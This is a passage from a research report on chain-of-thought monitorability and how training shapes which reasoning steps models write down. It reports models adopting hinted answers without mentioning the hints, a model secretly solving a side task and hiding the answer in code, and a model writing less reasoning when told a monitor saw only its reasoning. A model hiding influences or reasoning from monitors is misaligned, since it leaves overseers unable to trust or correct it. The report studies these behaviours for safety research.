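The same reasoning helps explain why models leave out hints. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers, which favours text that helps to produce them, such as intermediate results, recalled facts, reminders of the question and corrections. Writing "A professor suggested B" usually doesn't help, because the model can already read the hint in the prompt on every pass. Mentioning it can be useful when the model is about to reconsider its answer ("Wait, the professor suggested B, so perhaps I should reconsider"), and this is one of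 the places where models often mention it.

A hint can affect a model's answer without appearing in the text, by slightly shifting many small choices. In each sentence, the model picks a fact to recall, a detail to stress or a doubt to pursue, and several options may be reasonable. As an invented example, suppose a model writes 21 sentences, each of which independently supports A or B, and then gives the answer with more support. If each sentence is equally likely to support either, the model answers B half the time. If a hint raises the chance that a sentence supports B to 60%, the model answers B 83% of the time. A reader who checked each sentence separately could still find nothing wrong.

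Researchers collected chains of thought in which a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had adopted a wrong answer from a hint attributed to a professor without mentioning the hint. They copied the opening sentences into a prompt that had no hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model tended to give the hinted answer. Later sentences may come close to stating the answer, which would explain part of the rise. But the early ones already had some effect, as one would expect if the hint had influenced the text throughout. In a few informal tests, the researchers also asked stronger models to find the flaw in such chains. These models could easily answer the question when they saw it without the chain, but they often agreed with the faulty reasoning.

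To favour a sentence because it leads towards B, the model has to detect the connection within a single pass. If a plan took many steps to work out, the model would need to write at least some of them.

Some steps are therefore much easier to make a model write than others. If a step is too hard to do silently, the model has to write something that carries out the step, or it won't reach the answer. The model can leave out an easy step and still reach the answer, so a developer who wants to see that step has to reward the model specifically for writing it or prevent it from reaching the answer otherwise. Most of the steps the factory manager needs are easy. The model might need written arithmetic to calculate from the pressure readings when the tank would exceed its limit, but it wouldn't need any to get from a stuck valve to rising pressure.

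OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on a model it released that September, has an example of each kind. For the hard kind, OpenAI told Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to work on a software task while secretly solving a mathematics problem and hiding the numerical answer in their code. OpenAI used problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Sol almost completely failed some problems that it could usually solve. Astra solved them, but a second model, told to look for irrelevant mathematics in Astra's reasoning and actions, caught it every time.

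In the easy example, Astra was asked which official had been known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It filled its chain of thought with sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near the window. It still answered correctly because recalling a name takes no written steps.

### Astra and recurrent depth

As models improve, they can do harder steps without writing them down, and the increase with Astra was large. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured the difficulty of the competition mathematics problems that each model could solve half the time without written reasoning. It expressed difficulty as the time a person would need. OpenAI reports the results as 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high because the model's training data may have included some of the problems.

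Recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, may be a contributor. In the week of the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used this technique, in which the activations go through some of the layers several times before the model produces a token. For example, a model with 60 layers that runs 20 of them three times has the equivalent of 100 layers in each pass. The model can take more steps per token without getting larger, which reduces its need to write down intermediate results.

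Hashim (2026) notes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the report. Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Kahn (2026) writes in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses* that other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Several safety experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

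Pachocki's figure is reassuring about long chains of reasoning, since doubling the depth of a pass can't replace thousands of written tokens, but less so about short ones. Depth limits how many steps a model can take in sequence, but a better model can do more within the same limit, for instance by recalling a result that an older model had to derive or by working on several parts of a problem at once. A modest depth is therefore compatible with an eightfold rise in the difficulty of the problems that Astra solves without writing out the steps.

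It is unclear how much recurrent depth contributed to that rise. Astra also follows instructions about the style and content of its chain of thought far more often than earlier models did, and OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" architecture does not explain this change. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the wider decline in how well people can monitor the model to greater intelligence rather than to architecture.

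Two months later, however, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Making a base model better at predicting text, which every developer is trying to do, also improves it. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the reasoning into words. Models would therefore probably go on leaving more steps unwritten even if nobody looped their layers.

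OpenAI used Sol as a monitor to read Astra's chains of thought and answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted cue had changed its answer. Sol did worse than it did with its own chains, mostly because Astra's were shorter and sometimes empty. On several tests, the difference largely disappeared when Astra wrote longer chains.

On one set of health questions, where the cue was a patient's opinion, the cue shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought left it out and gave reasons that looked independent of it. This is what one would expect from an influence that tilts small choices. Oddly, Astra's final answers on the same questions acknowledged the cue more often than Sol's did. A factor missing from the chain of thought can thus appear in the answer, so a researcher who scores only one of the two texts may count a factor as omitted when it is mentioned in the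 other.

Models sometimes omit steps for reasons other than a lack of usefulness. In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy computer system and, in some runs, told Astra that a monitor would see only its reasoning. In those runs, Astra wrote substantially less reasoning, and it wrote none during some successful attacks, although nobody had told it to hide anything. The task was the same with and without the message, so its difficulty cannot explain the missing reasoning. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

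There was little sign of a private code like the one in the Catalan example. OpenAI did not find Astra hiding necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. The UK institute could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, though it was more compressed than Sol's and more often contained phrases with no clear meaning. For now, steps that readers cannot find are more likely to be absent from the text than disguised in it.

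### Turning internal activity into text

Steps that a model never writes may still leave traces in its activations, which are just long lists of numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to translate them. They start with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, learns to turn an activation $h$ into a description in words, and the second, the reconstructor, learns to turn the description back into an activation:

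$$h \;\rightarrow\; \text{description} \;\rightarrow\; \hat{h}$$

Training rewards the two copies jointly for making $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. The reconstructor receives only the description, so omitting something important about the activation should make the reconstruction worse.

On three Claude models, the descriptions grew more informative as training went on. For example, they revealed a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. During pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the method also found cases in which the model's activity indicated that it was being tested, although the model had not written this. The researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods. The behavioural tests could not supply this kind of evidence, which can point to a factor that was present inside the model but absent from its text.

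The translation is also written by a language model, however, so it too can sound plausible without being accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. The verbaliser could add a plausible detail that was never in the activation, as long as this did little harm to the reconstruction. In principle, the two copies could also develop a private code, using phrases in ways that a human reader would misunderstand.

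The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a narrower tool that does not use free text. It reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. On the Dallas question, a perfect lens would show "Texas" in those layers. The J-lens relies on Jacobians, tables of numbers that record how a small change at one point in the network would change the result at a later point, and averages them over many positions in a text. Some positions contribute mostly noise, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort the activations at each layer into clusters, fit a separate table to each cluster, and give little weight to clusters with poor readouts. In their tests, this version more reliably found the intermediate results that a model used in its reasoning. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

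Lindsey writes that the growth of silent reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations directly. His team at Anthropic has shifted its focus from fully explaining a network's mechanisms to work that is likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

Even an accurate readout would not show whether the model used what it represented. If a lens showed "valve" while a model was writing that the budget cut caused the evacuation, that representation might have contributed to the verdict, or it might only reflect a word in the incident file. To find out, a researcher would have to change the activation and see whether the verdict changed, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California.

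## What token-level training on example explanations teaches

A model can infer rising pressure from a stuck valve without writing the step down, so whether it writes that step depends largely on how its developers trained it to explain. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning on example rationales, some written by people and many of the others by larger models. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes the standard way to train on model-written rationales, known as distillation. A large "teacher" model writes a rationale and an answer for each question, developers discard those with wrong answers, and a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the rest.

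### The loss

For a question $x$ and a reference rationale of $n$ tokens, the student's loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

Here $r_t$ is the $t$-th token of the reference, $r_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next in the reference. The loss is called cross-entropy, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A token's loss is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 nats for a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 nats for 0.01. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the average loss over all the examples.

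Most examples also include an answer. In *Keypoint-based Progressive Chain-of-Thought Distillation for LLMs*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2024) write the standard loss with a second sum of the same form over the answer's tokens, each of which the model predicts from the question, the rationale and the answer so far.

The training loss weights every token equally, whether it is "the" or "valve", and has no term for events or the links between them. The model predicts each token from the earlier words of the reference explanation, so it never writes a whole explanation during this training, and nothing checks whether one it wrote would be complete.

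The formula also doesn't measure how the model reaches its answer. *SCOTT* (2023) puts the rationale before the answer in its training examples so that the rationale can influence the answer. But a model that ignores the rationale and predicts the answer directly from the question can have the same low loss as one that uses every step, so preventing this shortcut requires a different kind of objective.

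### Why the likeliest explanation skips the valve

Suppose developers collect 1,000 explanations of accidents like the one at the factory, and each begins "The budget cut postponed a repair, so the". In 600 of them, the next word is "tank", and the explanation moves on to the leak without E2 (the valve sticks) or E3 (pressure builds). In the other 400, the next word is "valve", and the explanation includes both steps. Nothing in the incident files indicates which kind of explanation an accident has.

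If the model gives skipping a probability of $q$, its average loss at this word is

$$-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$$

This is lowest where $0.6/q = 0.4/(1-q)$, which gives $q = 0.6$. The best-fitting model copies the proportion in its examples. A larger model would end up at the same value, and so would a model trained on ten times as many examples in the same proportion.

What the user reads also depends on how the software chooses words from the model's probabilities. If it always picks the likeliest token, as several of the studies below did when they tested their students, it picks "tank" every time. The model then leaves out the two steps in every explanation, although the references left them out in 60% of cases. If the software instead drew words at random according to their probabilities, 40% of explanations would mention the valve.

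The loss even penalizes a model that explains the accident fully. A model that included the valve 99% of the time would have an average loss of 2.77 nats at this word, compared with 1.85 for a model that skipped it 99% of the time and 0.67 for the best-fitting model.

The signal from the complete references is also weak. When a reference includes the valve and the model gave that a probability of 0.4, the loss is $-\ln 0.4$, or about 0.92 nats. "Stuck" and the words that follow add little, because they are fairly easy to predict after "valve". Averaged over a reference of 60 tokens, 0.92 nats is 0.015 nats per token. If the examples use "postponed", "delayed" and "deferred" equally often, choosing between those three adds 1.10 nats, so a choice of synonym can add more to the loss than two causal steps.

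Real collections are less tidy than this example. Reports for engineers probably mention the valve more often than news stories do, and a model can learn that difference, so a user may get an explanation that includes the valve by asking for an engineer's report. Picking the most likely word can also help the reader. If 60% of the references had included the two steps, the model would include them every time.

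Complete references don't solve the whole problem. The film chains that Ghermi and colleagues used for fine-tuning included every event, yet the student still gained far more in similarity than in causal content. Those chains didn't teach the model to skip events, but it still had to name the right ones. A model that writes "pump" where the reference has "valve" may lose a nat or two on that word while matching the rest of the sentence almost perfectly.

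### Steps that seemed too obvious to write

People who write worked solutions tend to leave out what they find trivial. *Mind the Gap* (2025) calls the result a "thought leap". In its example, the task is to find how many throws of two eight-sided dice guarantee that some total comes up twice. The solution gives the range of totals as 2 to 16, then adds 15 + 1 to get 16 throws, without saying that there are 15 possible totals. A reader who subtracts 2 from 16 gets 14 and may wonder where the 15 came from.

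To see what such gaps do to a student, the researchers deleted intermediate steps from MetaMathQA, a large set of mathematics problems with solutions, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each version. They then tested it on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. These are the results after 200 training updates:

| Steps deleted from each solution | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 67.6% |
| One | 62.8% |
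| Two | 60.4% |
| Three | 39.8% |
| All but the final one | 13.7% |

The figure for three deletions was unstable, moving between 27% and 48% over the second half of training, though it never came near the others. The deletions were random, so many removed a calculation that no human author would have skipped, and natural gaps are probably less harmful. The students presumably learned to write shorter solutions and then lacked the intermediate results they needed, but the researchers measured only accuracy and did not count the steps in the students' solutions.

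In arithmetic, a student model that skips a hard step gets the answer wrong, so measuring accuracy helps reveal the omission. Accuracy can't reveal a missing step in an explanation of the factory accident, because the manager's question already includes the fact that the staff evacuated.

### Rationales written backwards from the answer

Many collections of questions include verified answers, but few of them include the reasoning. Developers often fill the gap by showing a model both the question and the answer and having it write the steps between them. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, object that the student model then learns from rationales written with the answer already known, though it will have to find answers itself. They describe the style of these rationales as "linear, confident, and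 non-exploratory".

A teacher that already has the verdict on the factory can write an explanation without considering whether the tank wall had rusted or checking the pressure readings to rule that out. It can go directly from the budget to the leak, and the reference explanation will then lack the steps that an honest investigation would have needed.

Peng and colleagues measured how strongly the answer shaped a rationale in three ways. One was how many of the answer's distinctive words turned up in it. Another was how well the rationale let a model predict the answer. The third, trajectory anchoring, tracks the answer's influence while the model is writing:

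$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[H(\,\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t}) - H(\,\cdot \mid Q, A^*, R_{<t})\Big]$$

$Q$ is the question, $A^*$ the known answer and $R_{<t}$ the rationale so far. $H$ is the entropy of the next token, which is high when many continuations are about equally likely. The score is high if seeing the answer makes each next token much more predictable.

An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end. The researchers compared this with a remedy of their own, in which the model first writes a skeleton of labelled steps such as "plan", "retrieve" and "infer", with no specific values, and then fills it in. The scores are on a scale that runs roughly from reasoning written without sight of the answer to the answer itself passed off as reasoning:

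| Instruction to the model | Words from the answer | Trajectory anchoring | Predictability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the question to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Stronger warning not to reveal it | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer removed a few telltale words but made the writing depend on the answer slightly more. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who are told not to think of a white bear and then can't stop, but we can't tell from the entropies whether anything similar happens inside the model. A high score in the last column is also not clearly a fault, because a sound derivation should make its answer predictable. A lower score there could mean less leakage or weaker reasoning. The researchers argue that it doesn't mean weaker reasoning,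 because students trained on the skeleton rationales did better.

Fine-tuning made those students worse at competition mathematics. Before this training, Qwen3-8B solved 70.0% of the problems in AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. After fine-tuning on rationales written backwards with the plain instruction, it solved 33.3%. With the best version of the skeleton method, which uses a teacher fine-tuned to write skeletons, it solved 44.2%. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 73.3% to 56.7% with the plain instruction and to 59.2% with the skeleton version.

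Backward writing is probably not responsible for all of that drop. The training questions came from LMArena, where people put everyday requests to chatbots. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that these contain little competition-level mathematics, so any training on them might have lowered the score. The AIME comparison lacks a student trained on the same questions with rationales written forwards. The study includes such a student only on a benchmark of open-ended requests, using a smaller set of questions, and there the penalty for seeing the answer was small. The student with forward rationales scored 45.2, against 44.0 for the student with plain backward rationales. With another teacher and grader, the scores were 37.8 and 35.4.

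None of these numbers is a count of missing steps. The closest measure comes from a test in which two other models graded 500 rationales on whether they could stand on their own as derivations. The average grade given by GPT-5.4 rose from 3.58 for plain backward rationales to 4.41 for the best skeleton version, and the average given by Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 4.38 to 4.74. These grades are for the training material, and judges of this kind often overlook omissions.

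### What a right answer filters out

The standard method keeps a rationale if its answer is correct, which removes many bad examples but not all the incomplete or muddled ones. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes a muddled rationale for a problem in which a student must choose four courses out of six, including English and at least one mathematics course. The model split the task into overlapping cases, counted some choices twice, and added 3 + 3 + 3 to get 9. Nine is correct, so the rationale would pass the filter. The researchers examined ten rationales with correct answers from each of two teacher models and judged four from one and two from the other to be fundamentally flawed.

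They then fine-tuned student models on rationales that all ended in a wrong answer. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B reached 29% after training on human-written solutions, 38% on model-written rationales with correct answers, and 40% on model-written rationales with wrong ones. Correctness mattered more on a harder number puzzle, where the same model scored 36% with the correct rationales and 16% with the wrong ones.

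Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. Many of the wrong rationales contain good steps before a late mistake, and a model learns more easily from rationales written in a style like its own. To test the second idea, they had a larger model paraphrase the human solutions to a set of competition problems and told it to add no new details. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's accuracy on such problems from 17% to 20%, a modest gain that came from the change in wording.

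This matters for judging the repairs that follow, because nearly all of them are evaluated by accuracy. If a student can improve because someone rephrased its examples, or even when every example ends in a wrong answer, then better answers are poor evidence that its explanations have become more complete. They are even weaker evidence that the answers depend on what it writes.

### Filling the gaps in the data

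The most direct remedy is to change the reference explanations without changing the loss. *Mind the Gap* introduces CoT-Bridge, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model fine-tuned to find missing steps and write them. Its 588,000 training cases were made from solutions of at least six steps. Most had one to three steps deleted, and about a fifth were left intact so that the model would also learn when to add nothing. On test solutions, CoT-Bridge located 78% of the deletions, while Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger general model given only a prompt, located 34%.

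They then ran CoT-Bridge over two public training sets and fine-tuned students on the original and the expanded versions. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Student and training set | Original solutions | Gaps filled by the prompted 72B model | Gaps filled by CoT-Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MetaMathQA | 33.1% | 31.1% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NuminaMath | 43.9% | 48.4% | 49.7% |
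| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MetaMathQA | 42.6% | 44.8% | 45.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 52.9% | 54.4% | 56.3% |

When a version of the tool wrote steps at random positions instead, the gain in the last row shrank from 3.4 points to 0.6. So the improvement depends on where the new steps go, not just on the solutions being longer.

The size of the gains is less certain than their direction. One of the six benchmarks has only 40 problems but counts for a sixth of the average. Without it, the largest gain, in the second row, falls from 5.9 points to 3.9. The researchers also retrained after removing inserted steps by position. On NuminaMath, removing the 56% that fell in the middle of a solution lowered the score by 3.4 points, and removing the 2% at the end lowered it by 3.0. It would be odd for so few steps to matter so much, so some of these differences may be chance variation between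 training runs.

CoT-Bridge added about 1.8 steps per solution to MetaMathQA and 1.9 to NuminaMath. Either gaps are very common in these datasets or the tool inserts too many steps, which is possible because four fifths of its training examples had something missing. The model DeepSeek-R1 rated the expanded solutions as more coherent than the originals, which is evidence of completeness in the training data. The study measured the student models' accuracy, but not the coverage or faithfulness of what they wrote.

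Still, the factory example suggests why a repair like this could improve coverage too. If a tool found 78% of the explanations' gaps, the share of references that skip the valve would fall from 60% to 13%, and the most likely word after "so the" would become "valve". The tool would only need to find enough gaps to make complete references the majority.

In a mathematical solution, the steps on either side of a gap largely determine what belongs in it, but in an explanation of a real event they can leave several possibilities. If an explanation goes straight from a budget cut to a leaking tank, the missing step could be a stuck valve or a rusted wall. A tool that saw only the explanation would have to guess, and a student trained on its guesses would learn to state causes that sound right. The tool therefore needs to take the missing step from the incident file.

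### Raising the price of the decisive words

Another approach keeps the references and changes how much each token counts:

$$L_w = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t \ln p_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

The weight $w_t$ is high for tokens that matter and low for the rest. Two studies from 2024 chose the weights in different ways.

*Beyond Imitation* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with an example of a student model that copied its teacher's style but not its reasoning. The question describes two magenta and three silver phone chargers on the floor, among other things, and asks how many chargers remain after somebody removes everything magenta. The student's explanation followed the teacher's almost word for word until it said that two silver chargers were left instead of three.

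To find the words that determine an answer, they had the teacher, ChatGPT, write pairs of closely matching rationales, one reaching the right conclusion and the other a wrong one. The tokens that differ, about 4.7% of the text, are the key steps. After ordinary fine-tuning, a second round of training makes the student more likely to produce the key tokens of the right rationale and, with a fortieth of the weight, less likely to produce those of the wrong one. All other tokens get zero weight in this round.

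With LLaMA2-7B as the student, ordinary distillation averaged 41.8% over five reasoning benchmarks. Also training the student on the wrong rationales, marked as wrong, raised the average to 43.8%, and the full method reached 46.5%. Without its second round, the full method averaged 44.3%, so the weighting added about two points. Dai and colleagues also had GPT-4 score how well each rationale reflected the key steps of the problem. Their student's scores were closer to the teacher's than those of the ordinarily distilled student. This is some evidence about coverage, though a wrong step can lower such a score as well as a missing one.

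Feng and colleagues learn the weights instead. A small network masks as many words of a rationale as it can while still letting a second model predict the answer from the question and the remaining words. The network can mask "just" and "simply" in "we just need to simply add up the calories", but it has to keep "30 + 80 = 110". Because the last step of a rationale often reveals the answer, the second model must also be able to predict the answer from the beginning of the rationale alone, cut off at any point. The student trains on the final steps first and gradually works up to the whole rationale.

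The LLaMA-7B student solved 46.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 41.6% for the best of four earlier distillation methods. With equal weights and everything else unchanged, it solved 42.6%. On a set of common-sense questions, the weights added 2.7 points. The evaluation measured only accuracy.

Could weights bring back the valve? Suppose the word "valve" in the 400 complete references gets a weight of $w$ and "tank" in the others keeps a weight of 1. The best-fitting probability of skipping becomes

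$$q = \frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4w}$$

which drops below one half as soon as $w$ exceeds 1.5. A fairly small change in the weight would therefore turn a model that always skips the step into one that always includes it.

Neither study sets its weights that way, however. One compares a right rationale with a wrong one to find the words that change the answer, so a step missing from both gets no weight. The other learns which words predict the answer, and it can also overlook steps, because "the tank leaked" is enough to predict an evacuation. An engineer who wants to prevent the next accident needs to know about the valve, but that detail adds little to a prediction of how this one ended. To give the valve enough weight, researchers would have to base the weights on the causal chain.

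### Teaching the rationale and the answer separately

*Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation* (2024) splits training into two tasks. The student learns to write the rationale from the question, with no answer in the target text, and separately learns to give the answer from the question and the rationale. Given a new question, it writes the rationale first and then the answer. The idea is that a student trained to produce the rationale and answer together may pick up chance associations between questions and answers, which interfere with learning the reasoning.

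The two tasks are the same two sums that make up the standard loss, and separating them mainly changes their balance. An answer is often a single token after a 60-token rationale, so it has very little effect on an average over all tokens. A separate loss lets developers set the answer's influence directly. As its title indicates, the method is meant to help students generalise to new kinds of question, which is a matter of accuracy.

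This method has limits as a remedy for missing steps. The rationale task still trains the student to copy whatever the references contain, so a student trained on the 1,000 accident explanations would still leave out the valve. The answer task still includes the question, so the student can still use the shortcut.

### Reasoning about which events are causes

These studies all use mainly mathematics or general reasoning questions. Zhao and Yan (2026), in *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, come closer to explanations of events. They give a model a sentence from a news story and ask whether one event in it caused another. Small models almost always answer yes. In one story, a lawyer argued that an actress should stay at a clinic until a judge approved her placement, and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered that his arguing caused the approval.

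Existing datasets for this task had only yes-or-no labels, so Zhao and Yan constructed rationales. A very large model wrote two demonstrations, a mid-sized one followed them to explain thousands of other pairs, and the researchers kept those with correct answers. The small student then rewrote the rationales in its own words before training on them. To measure the bias, they subtract a model's accuracy on unrelated pairs from its accuracy on causal pairs. The two accuracies below follow from the averages and gaps they report:

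| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Causal pairs correct | Unrelated pairs correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct question | 94.7% | 11.2% | 83.5 |
| Untrained, told to reason step by step | 86.4% | 16.6% | 69.8 |
| Untrained, shown worked examples | 90.1% | 20.5% | 69.6 |
| Fine-tuned on yes-or-no labels | 90.1% | 23.4% | 66.7 |
| Fine-tuned on constructed rationales | 69.1% | 62.9% | 6.3 |

Training on rationales nearly closed the gap, while training on labels alone barely helped. Average accuracy rose from 53% to 66%, and the improvement carried over to two other collections of news text. Longer rationales also worked better. The gap was about 60 points with rationales averaging 242 tokens and about 31 points with rationales averaging 482 tokens. However, different models wrote the two sets, so length wasn't the only difference.

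A model can have a small gap and still judge poorly, since a coin toss would have a gap of zero. The trained model rejects far more false links, but it also misses 31% of the true ones, up from 5%. This matters for explanations that leave out causes, because a model that has become more reluctant to call anything a cause could drop the link from the valve to the pressure along with the invented ones.

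Zhao and Yan also added misleading remarks to the prompts, such as a statement that two causally related events had no causal relationship. Average accuracy fell by only three points, which they take as a sign of stable causal reasoning. The small drop does show that the answers didn't simply follow the remarks, but they scored only the final yes or no. They didn't check whether the rationales covered the steps between two events or whether the answers depended on them.

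### Right answers before right steps

*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence on what the ordinary loss teaches when every reference is complete. The researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial facts, which let them make every worked example follow the same order and leave nothing out. In a typical task, the model must name the tallest of three people, and the reference lists the three heights before giving the name. The models learned all the individual facts but had to apply the procedure to people who had never appeared in a worked example.

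Training on complete traces (the written steps before the answer) helped a great deal. On a task of sorting three people by height, a model trained with traces got 92% of the order right, compared with 18% for one trained on answers alone. On a task that required linking a person to her employer, the employer to a city, and the city to a country, accuracy was 100% with traces and 0% without them.

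The model learned to give correct answers before it learned to write correct traces, though. Pengmei and colleagues tracked the gap between how often the final answer was correct and how often both the answer and the entire trace were. The gap was close to zero at the start of training because the model could get neither right. It widened as the model gave correct answers after skipping or contradicting steps, then closed late in training. On harder tasks, the gap was larger and took longer to close. The researchers warn that stopping training too early may leave a model in the middle phase.

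Some of the gap comes from guessing and scoring. A model that guesses one of three people is right a third of the time regardless of what it wrote beforehand, and the sorting task gave partial credit for answers but none for traces. The models were also tiny by current standards and had not learned ordinary language, so the timing may be quite different when developers fine-tune a large chatbot. Still, the finding means that a levelled-off accuracy curve doesn't prove the written steps have caught up.

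Pengmei and colleagues call the gap "unfaithfulness", but it is closer to what this report calls coverage, because the trace is compared with a known correct procedure rather than with the process that produced the answer. When the gap closes, the trace and the answer are both right, but the model may or may not be using the trace to reach the answer.

In another of their tasks, the model had to find the one item that met several conditions, and the trace listed the candidates for each condition. With two conditions, the intermediate steps were right 93% of the time on new items but the final answer only 1% of the time, so the model had learned to write out the evidence but not to draw the conclusion from it.

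## Prompting a model to reason in steps or in subquestions

A user who cannot retrain a model can still change its prompt. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a question gets the model to write a chain of thought before it answers, so the steps can influence the answer.

The instruction guarantees only that order. The model can still take a shortcut from the question to the answer, and the instruction doesn't specify which steps to write. If training has taught a model to go straight from the budget cut to the leak, it may well list only the budget cut, the leak and the evacuation as its steps.

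### Asking for everything that mattered

One could tell the model to report whatever influenced it. Mehta tried this in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), testing 11 models in December 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each multiple-choice question came with a hint, such as "A user who is usually correct believes the answer is C", that pointed to a wrong option.

With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made practically no difference (21.8%). When they were told to check the question for hints, state any they found, and say whether they would follow or ignore them, they mentioned the hint in 100% of trials. In a later experiment with more kinds of hint, the rate was 85 to 90%.

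When Mehta left the hints out, models given the third prompt still appeared to report one in 68.2% of 220 trials. For example, when asked to name the largest mammal, Claude Opus 4 listed the fact that the blue whale is a well-known answer as a potential hint. In a separate comparison, the instruction cut accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of answers that followed the hint from 29.5% to 53.2%. This may be partly because the wording presents following the hint as acceptable. DeepSeek-R1, for example, correctly recalled that Canberra is the capital of Australia, then chose Sydney because a tag in the question marked that answer as confirmed by the system.

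The 100% and the 68.2% may be inflated because Mehta detected mentions by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", and no person checked the results. A reply of "I found no hints" contains one of those words, so it may have counted as a report. The 20.7% is not directly comparable to the rate in a standard hint test because it covers all trials, including those in which the model ignored the hint and so had no influence to disclose.

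Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints. They answered yes in 99.4% of the trials with the ordinary prompt, and Mehta concludes that they had deliberately left the hints out. But the follow-up question suggests that there was something to notice, and models that report hints in a plain question about mammals would probably answer yes anyway. It is safer to conclude that a prompt can easily change how often models mention influences, without making those reports accurate.

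### Subquestions in one context or several

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) limited the information available to the model while it reasoned, rather than prompting it to disclose more. They compared three kinds of prompt on 1,200 questions, 300 from each of four sets, using one Anthropic model built on the same base as Claude 1.3.

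The first method was an ordinary chain of thought. In the second, called chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes a subquestion and answers it before writing the next, all in one running text. For example, to decide whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model writes a subquestion about when each band formed and answers 1996 and 2004.

The third, factored decomposition, uses subquestions too but answers them separately:

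1. The model reads the question and lists subquestions.
2. It answers each subquestion in a fresh context, meaning a new prompt without the original question or the other subquestions. It then sees the answers, revises its list, and repeats this until it has what it needs.
3. It reads the original question again, together with all the subquestions and their answers, and gives a final answer.

Three of the measures in this table test faithfulness, using methods like the truncation, inserted-error and hint tests described earlier:

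| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to truncation | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted error | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy with a biased prompt | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

The truncation score is roughly the percentage of cases in which the model's answer changes when it sees only part of its reasoning, averaged over all the places to cut. Putting the subquestions in one context raised this score by almost nothing, while putting them in separate contexts nearly doubled it. In the test with inserted errors, by contrast, most of the gain came from the subquestion format, and separating the contexts added about five points.

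The inserted-error result may partly reflect how little information these texts repeat. The answer about the two bands depends on two dates, each stated once, so changing 2004 to 1990 reverses it. Inserting an error, like any other edit to the written steps, also can't reveal a factor that the model left out.

The last row is more relevant to omissions. It averages results for two biases. In one, the user says "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong option, then asks what the model thinks. In the other, the correct option is A in every worked example in the prompt. Radhakrishnan and colleagues never saw the model mention either bias in the reasoning they read, so they treat a drop in accuracy as a sign that the bias influenced the answer and the explanation left it out.

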